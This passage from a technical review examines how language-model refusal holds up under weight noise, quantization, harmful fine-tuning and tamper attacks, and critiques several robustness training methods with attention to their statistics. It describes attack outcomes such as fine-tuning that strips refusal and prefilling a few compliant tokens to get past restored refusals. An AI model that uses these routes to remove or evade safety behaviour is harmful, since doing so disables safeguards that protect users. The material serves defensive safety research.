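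The harmful direction is expected to be sharp because it comes from training that removed refusal, but the gap between it and a random direction is much smaller than in the example with 1,000 curved directions. In the one random direction from which Peng and colleagues printed replies, LLaMA2-7B-chat complied at 25% of the norm, about 25 times the harmful tolerance. If damage grows with the square of the distance, that is a factor of about 600 in damage, compared with 8 million in the example. Either curvature is spread over far more than 1,000 directions, or fine-tuning doesn't find the worst one. Both explanations are plausible, and one reply is weak evidence for choosing between them.

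Only some of the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous. Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that perpendicular movement quickly destroys safety, but this doesn't follow. Nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. By a formula that Peng and colleagues use, the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for 7 billion dimensions. If leaving the alignment direction were enough to break refusal, small random noise would break it too, and the safety basin experiments show that it usually doesn't.

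Their cosines have a related problem. They report an average cosine of 0.00063 between the alignment and harmful directions and 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random ones, and they take the lower figure as evidence of a special relationship. Random directions would average 0.0085 in about 9,000 dimensions, not 7 billion, so that figure can't be a single cosine over the whole model. If the 0.00063 figure is such a cosine, it is about 66 times as large as chance would produce, which would make the harmful direction less perpendicular to the alignment direction than a random one.

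They also built a fine-tuning method that penalises the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment direction. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, it cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the new task. This is a good practical result, but it doesn't show that the geometric explanation is correct. If the alignment direction is a single direction, the penalty applies to almost every possible update, so the method might work just by keeping the weights close to where they started.

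Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the worst ones more directly. They found wide basins along random directions, which grew with model size, and consistently sharp loss along the worst directions. Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights in directions close to the worst ones. The effect of model size on random directions fits the derivation above. At a fixed norm, average damage depends on tr(H)/d, so adding weights with little curvature reduces the average damage from random noise but not the damage along the sharpest direction.

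Chen and colleagues also prove that the size of a basin limits how much damage any fine-tuning can do. Limits of this type can be very loose, as a simple version shows. Let F(θ) be the average ASR over copies of the model with Gaussian noise of scale ρ. A change δ to the weights shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the overlap between the two clouds gives

|F(θ + δ) − F(θ)| ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2ρ)) − 1.

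When ‖δ‖ = ρ, this limit allows a change of up to 38 percentage points, and when ‖δ‖ = 4ρ, it allows up to 95. For a model with 8 billion weights and noise 10% as large as the weights, 4ρ is less than five millionths of the weights' norm. The limit holds in every direction, but it rules out almost nothing when ‖δ‖ is 1% of that norm.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* supports the assumption that curvature is concentrated, arguing that alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions. It also argues that ordinary fine-tuning can drift into these directions even if its first steps avoid them, because the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path. The distance moved in the sensitive directions grows roughly as t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, or roughly as t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by about 16.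 This is a theoretical result about small changes, but it suggests that a model could pass a safety check early in fine-tuning shortly before its refusals fail.

### What tamper-resistance tests add

Tests of tamper resistance search for directed changes instead of sampling random ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences. Seven use harmful data or change the model's internal values, and the other two fine-tune the model on harmless data. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that damaged safety most while lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value.

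They scored replies with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the harmful reply is, so a score of 0.86 does not mean an attack success rate (ASR) of 86%.

Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models less safe, with an average score of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

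Most of the defences made little difference. A method called TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. However, the model defended with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Larger models did no better in early results. After one type of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Even if larger models resist random noise better, as Chen and colleagues found, they don't seem to resist tampering better.

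The limit on lost capability matters for the same reason as the functional tests described earlier. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, their search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Their check is fairly coarse. It uses 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the permitted fall is only 4.5 points. Picking the most harmful of 40 attempts will therefore sometimes favour one that passed by luck. They justify relying on MMLU-Pro by noting that when it fell by at least 10%, four other capability scores did too in 79% to 89% of cases. This shows that the scores often fall together, but the limit relies on the other scores holding up whenever MMLU-Pro does, which these figures don't establish.

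Most of these tests compare the model before and after tampering. The *TamperTest* framework instead tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure. Two models that end up equally unsafe can therefore get different scores if safety declined more slowly in one of them. This is useful if damage starts slowly and then accelerates.

Neither framework replaces a noise test for memory faults, because knowing an attacker's best direction reveals little about how often an accident will cause harm. The directed test is the relevant one for open weights, though, since anyone can fine-tune them. It can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a better search might still find a harmful change. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands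 of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams tested them.

A mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that such a proof is hard to get even for simple networks. Checking that a network stays safe for every combination of weights within given ranges is, in general, as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, even when the ranges are very narrow. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular network, but no efficient method is likely to work for all networks.

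## Training refusal to survive perturbation

Extra safety training can improve a perturbed model in two ways. It can lower ASR with and without noise, or it can make ASR rise less when the weights change. The ASR of the perturbed model is the sum of two parts:

A(θ + δ) = A(θ) + [A(θ + δ) − A(θ)].

Papers often report only the ASR after perturbation, and a fall in that figure can hide a larger increase caused by the perturbation. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct ordinary safety training, which cut its ASR from 30.7% to 9.3%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. With weight noise at σ = 2, training also cut ASR, from 39.0% to 25.2%. But the rise caused by the noise nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.9 points. The trained model was safer at every level of weight noise, yet less robust by this report's definition of safety robustness. One likely reason is that noise could also turn some of the original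 model's many compliant replies into refusals, which would offset part of the rise.

A smaller rise can come from lower sensitivity to noise or from a larger refusal margin. In the threshold model from the section on random noise, a refusal with a margin of 4 nats has a 2.3% chance of breaking when the noise typically shifts margins by 2 nats. Training that makes the model less sensitive might halve that shift, which lowers the chance to 0.003%. Training could instead raise the margin to 6 nats, which lowers the chance to 0.1% without changing the model's sensitivity.

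Training that raises margins on harmful requests may also raise them on harmless ones, making the model refuse those too. Only an over-refusal test can rule this out, and none of the papers on the four training methods below reports one.

### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues designed their method to reduce the robustness gap, E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ), where f is the safety-training loss. They use zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope of the loss from its value at randomly perturbed weights instead of computing the gradient directly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method works as follows:

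1. Train the model in the ordinary way, with gradients, for 100 steps on 800 safety examples.
2. Add noise to one layer at a time, then quantize one layer at a time, and measure how much each change raises the loss on safety data. Add the two rises, with a weight on the second, to get a score for each layer, and select the highest-scoring layers (12, 24, 29 and 31).
3. Draw a random direction v that covers only those layers, and measure the loss at θ + βv and θ − βv, where β is a small number.
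4. Estimate the gradient as v[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)]/(2β), apparently averaged over eight draws of v, and move the weights a short way against it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has had ten updates.

If the loss is higher at θ + βv than at θ − βv, the update moves away from v. One such estimate is very noisy, but its average over all v is exactly the gradient of

f_β(θ) = E[f(θ + βv)],

which is the average loss in the neighbourhood of θ. By the approximation in the previous section, this average is about f(θ) + ½β² tr(H) for small β. Lowering it therefore reduces the average curvature, and with it the robustness gap, as well as the loss. Ordinary training stops when the slope at θ reaches zero, even if the loss rises steeply nearby.

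Liu and colleagues prove that one small enough zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap if the slope of f is zero. The step lowers the neighbourhood average by an amount proportional to its length, while f changes only with the square of that length. After 100 steps of ordinary training the slope is probably not zero, in which case most of each update is more safety training with a noisier gradient. The curvature contributes only a term proportional to β², and β was around 0.001.

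The method also samples very little of the weight space. Its ten updates measure slopes along eight directions each, or 80 in total, while the four selected layers contain about 870 million weights. It could still work if the loss depends mainly on a small number of directions, but a large effect would be surprising. The method is attractive because refinement took only 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training before it, and used about a third of the memory.

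### Did refinement reduce the gap?

The table shows ASR for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without noise and with weight noise at σ = 2. The gap in brackets is in percentage points of ASR and substitutes for the gap in loss that the theorem is about.

| Model | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% → 16.7% (6.0) | 8.3% → 22.3% (14.0) | 13.3% → 28.3% (15.0) |
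| After safety training | 6.7% → 12.0% (5.3) | 5.7% → 10.7% (5.0) | 7.3% → 14.7% (7.3) |
| After refinement | 7.0% → 10.7% (3.7) | 5.7% → 9.7% (4.0) | 7.7% → 15.6% (7.9) |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary safety training. Refinement then narrows the gap when measured by two of the judges' scores and widens it slightly when measured by the third's. An appendix table lists the last figure as 17.3% instead of 15.6%, with the same perplexity and task accuracy. Using 17.3% would make the gap 9.7 points.

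The changes from refinement are also small in absolute terms. The rates again suggest 300 prompts, the number of text requests in HarmBench outside its copyright category. If each prompt was tested with one draw of noise, refinement lowered the number of harmful replies under noise from 36 to 32. That is a drop of 1.3 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. Pairing the replies by prompt and applying McNemar's test would give p = 0.125 even if only four labels changed, all from harmful to not harmful. The gap between the numbers of harmful replies with and without noise shrank by five rather than four because the refined model gave one more harmful reply without noise.

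There is a more specific reason to doubt that refinement caused the change. Liu and colleagues also refined two other sets of layers, chosen by SNIP and WANDA, two methods that score weights for pruning.

| Layers refined | Perplexity, no noise | Perplexity, σ = 2 | HarmBench ASR, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4069 | 21.7101 | 12.0% |
| All | 9.4067 | 21.7099 | 12.0% |
| 13–16 (SNIP) | 9.4227 | 21.5331 | 10.7% |
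| 28–31 (WANDA) | 9.4228 | 21.5335 | 10.7% |
| 12, 24, 29, 31 (sensitivity) | 9.4229 | 21.5337 | 10.7% |

Refining all the layers left the noisy model's ASR unchanged according to all three judges. Refining only four layers changed both perplexity and ASR, and the changes were almost exactly the same for three quite different sets of layers. The cause must therefore be something the three runs share rather than the choice of layers. It may be the file format, because the hyperparameter table lists bfloat16 checkpoints only for the layer-selected runs, and rounding the weights when saving them could have caused the whole difference. This is a guess, but saving the unrefined model in bfloat16 and testing it again would show whether it is right.

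Refining all the layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct changed its ASR at σ = 2 by less than half a point, whichever judge scored it. The tests with selected layers seem to use a different noise scale, since σ = 2 gives a perplexity of 12.4 there and 22.5 elsewhere, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

### Refinement under other perturbations

Weight noise is close to what the method trains on, and the layer scores already account for quantization. Activation noise is the only perturbation tested that plays no part in the method. At α = 0.10, the HarmBench gap was 15.0 points for the original Llama, 14.4 after safety training and 12.9 after refinement. The gaps measured with the other two judges also shrank after refinement, by 2.3 and 3.5 points. These results are mildly encouraging, although at α = 0.12 the refined model's HarmBench ASR was slightly higher than the unrefined model's.

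The quantization results vary more. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, HarmBench ASR was 9.0% without refinement, 6.7% after refining all the layers and 9.0% with the sensitivity-based selection. The SNIP and WANDA selections gave 11.3% and 13.7%. Before quantization, the three layer-selected models had identical ASRs and perplexities within 0.0002 of each other, but the ASRs of their 4-bit copies differed by up to 4.7 points. A tiny change to the weights can make some of them round to a different level, and small errors easily flipped borderline replies in Kaya's 8-bit copies. One quantized copy per method is therefore too little evidence to rank the methods.

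With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the sensitivity-based selection looked best. It lowered ASR from 25.0% to 17.7% as measured by Llama Guard 3, the largest gain in the refinement tests on Llama. ASR fell much less when measured by the HarmBench classifier, from 14.7% to 12.3%, so some of the difference may come from how many replies were garbled.

Liu and colleagues controlled well for training time by comparing ten refinement steps with ten more steps of ordinary safety training. Refinement gave a lower average ASR under each type of perturbation and barely changed measured capability. These checks don't rule out that the refined model refuses more harmless requests. Showing that the advantage is real would also require repeating the comparison with several noise draws and quantized copies.

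### Three other training objectives

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShaPO, which trains against the worst small change to selected weights. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LAPT, which adds noise to activations during training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to restore refusal after fine-tuning has weakened it.

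| Method | Perturbation in training | Perturbation in testing | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaPO | Worst change to about 1% of neurons | None; new prompts and wrong training labels instead | None |
| LAPT | Random noise in one layer's activations | The same kind of noise | GSM8K, CommonsenseQA |
| Restoration | None | Random weight directions | GSM8K and three others |

#### Selective geometry control

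ShaPO starts with pairs of replies in which one is safer, and trains the model to prefer the safer one. Its objective is

minimize over θ: max L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ and ε limited to selected neurons,

where L is the preference loss. To choose the neurons, the researchers train a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe replies using the model's final-layer activations, then take the 1% of neurons whose output vectors align best with it. At every fifth training step, they move those neurons a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights.

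This objective targets the slope and the largest curvature within the selected neurons, rather than the average curvature targeted by zeroth-order refinement. On LLaMA-3-8B, the largest curvature was 9.5 after training with Dr.DPO, a preference method designed for noisy labels, and 6.2 with ShaPO. By the paper's approximation, the safe radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the largest curvature, so this reduction would enlarge the radius by about 23% if the loss and safety threshold stayed the same. The estimate applies only to changes within the selected neurons, and flatness in some directions gives little protection against a directed change in others, as the previous section explained.

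In the headline result, ASR averaged over four new prompt sets and two judges was 22.9% with DPO, the standard preference method, and 0.7% with the version of ShaPO that uses a separate reward model. But the two methods differ in several ways. This ShaPO version's scores on the training distribution match those of a variant built on Dr.DPO, and Dr.DPO alone reached 2.1%.

A cleaner experiment kept plain DPO and changed only the treatment of curvature. Average ASR on new prompts fell from 28.8% to 26.3% under one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% under the other. Applying the worst-case change to all the weights instead of selected neurons gave 26.8% and 15.1%, so most of this modest gain did not depend on the selection.

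Yang, Tao and colleagues never report ASR after perturbing the trained model's weights, so their results show that ASR is lower on new prompts but not whether it rises less under perturbation. They argue that a high win rate shows the model isn't overly cautious, but their win rate measures safety, so a model that refused more harmless requests could also score well.

#### Training with noisy activations

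LAPT adds a random vector u to the activations h of a vulnerable layer and minimizes

E[−log P(y | h + u)],

where y is the original safe reply. The researchers scale u to have the same mean and standard deviation as h, so the noise is about as large as the signal. By comparison, the strongest activation noise that Liu and colleagues used on Llama was 12%. After 20 training steps, they average the new weights with the old ones, choosing the mixture so that CommonsenseQA accuracy falls by no more than about 5 points.

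They then attack one layer at a time and average ASR over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

| Model | ASR with noise | ASR without noise, HEx-PHI | Share of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57% → 22% | 19.7% → 16.1% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% → 9% | 62.8% → 15.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 28% | 37.1% → 33.4% | 10% |

HEx-PHI is a separate set of harmful requests, so subtracting one column from the other would not give a valid shift. But in Llama-3.2-3B, ASR fell by 35 points with noise and by less than 4 without it, which suggests that the model became less sensitive to noise. In Qwen, ASR without noise fell by 47 points, so the result may mostly reflect a greater tendency to refuse. GSM8K accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points in the three models.

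The gain for Llama-3.1-8B is too small to trust. At the most vulnerable layer, its attack success rate fell from 35% to 30%, but in a separate test of the untrained model the rate varied with the random seed, at 42%, 56% and 65% for three seeds. The rates after training are all consistent with a test on only 40 prompts, in which case a rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 7 points. In a check, the judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of replies.

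Gu and colleagues did not test LAPT on weight noise or quantization, and resistance to activation noise may not carry over to either.

#### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues start from the fine-tuned model and solve

maximize L_harm(θ), subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_tuned) + 0.1,

where L_harm is the loss on harmful examples and L_task is the loss on the new task. They approximate the solution with the step

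Δθ = H_task⁻¹ ∇L_harm.

The gradient points towards a higher loss on harmful text. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian of the task loss shrinks the update in directions where that loss curves sharply and leaves more of it where the loss is flat. The method estimates the curvature from ten pairs of steps and gradients and updates only the small adapter matrices added during fine-tuning.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, restoration reduced harmful replies to AdvBench requests from 24.7% to 1.5%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to the 76.4% before fine-tuning. The researchers then measured VISAGE along random directions in the weights, which the method had not used in training. They compared the result with those of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and two protective methods, Vaccine and SaLoRA. Vaccine perturbs a model's internal states during safety training, and SaLoRA keeps fine-tuning away from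 features linked to safety.

VISAGE combines the ASR without noise and the rise in ASR under noise, but a rough calculation can separate them. If VISAGE is 100 minus the average ASR along the line, subtracting both VISAGE and the ASR without noise from 100 gives the average rise.

| Method | ASR without noise | VISAGE | Estimated average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 | 54 points |
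| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 | 52 points |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 | 65 points |
| Restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 | 42 points |

The comparison with SaLoRA is the best evidence here for a smaller rise in ASR under noise, because the two models differ by only 1.9 points without noise but by 24 points on VISAGE. SaLoRA also scores better than ordinary LoRA on VISAGE, even though its ASR rises more on average, because its ASR starts much lower.

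These figures are approximate because VISAGE leaves out points where ASR has reached 100%. They also come from one model, cover changes of up to 50% of the weights' norm, and include no capability score for the noisy copies. Raising the loss on harmful text might make the model answer harmful requests incoherently instead of refusing them, which would also lower ASR.

Restored refusals can also remain shallow. After restoration, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies 3.0% of the time when it wrote its own opening, but 63.0% of the time when the researchers supplied four tokens of a compliant reply as the opening. With those four tokens supplied, the rate was 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% before any fine-tuning.

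### Repairing or protecting a quantized model

A developer who knows exactly which quantized copy will ship needs refusal to survive only in that copy, not under every perturbation of that size. Q-resafe, a repair method from 2025, trains a quantized model to recover the safety behaviour of its full-precision original, mainly updating the weights it identifies as important to safety. Critical weight protection, from 2026, avoids retraining by identifying such weights and preserving them during quantization.

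Protecting the important weights takes little extra memory if there are few of them. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits instead of 4 adds an average of 0.12 bits per weight, plus the space to record their locations. But a random 1% of the weights would account for only about 1% of the squared rounding error, so the approach depends on finding weights with an unusually large effect on refusal. Yang, Tao and colleagues provide some support for this, since fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in their safety loss, although rounding error is not a worst-case change. The choice of score also matters, because SNIP, WANDA and the sensitivity test of Liu and colleagues selected largely different layers in the same model.

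Any repair should also work better than simply giving the full-precision model more safety training before quantizing it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the HarmBench attack success rate by 10.3 points in the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but by only 2.3 points after 100 steps of ordinary safety training. That training also lowered the 4-bit copy's average task accuracy from 65.3% to 62.7%. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same safety data, then test the 4-bit copies on new harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them.
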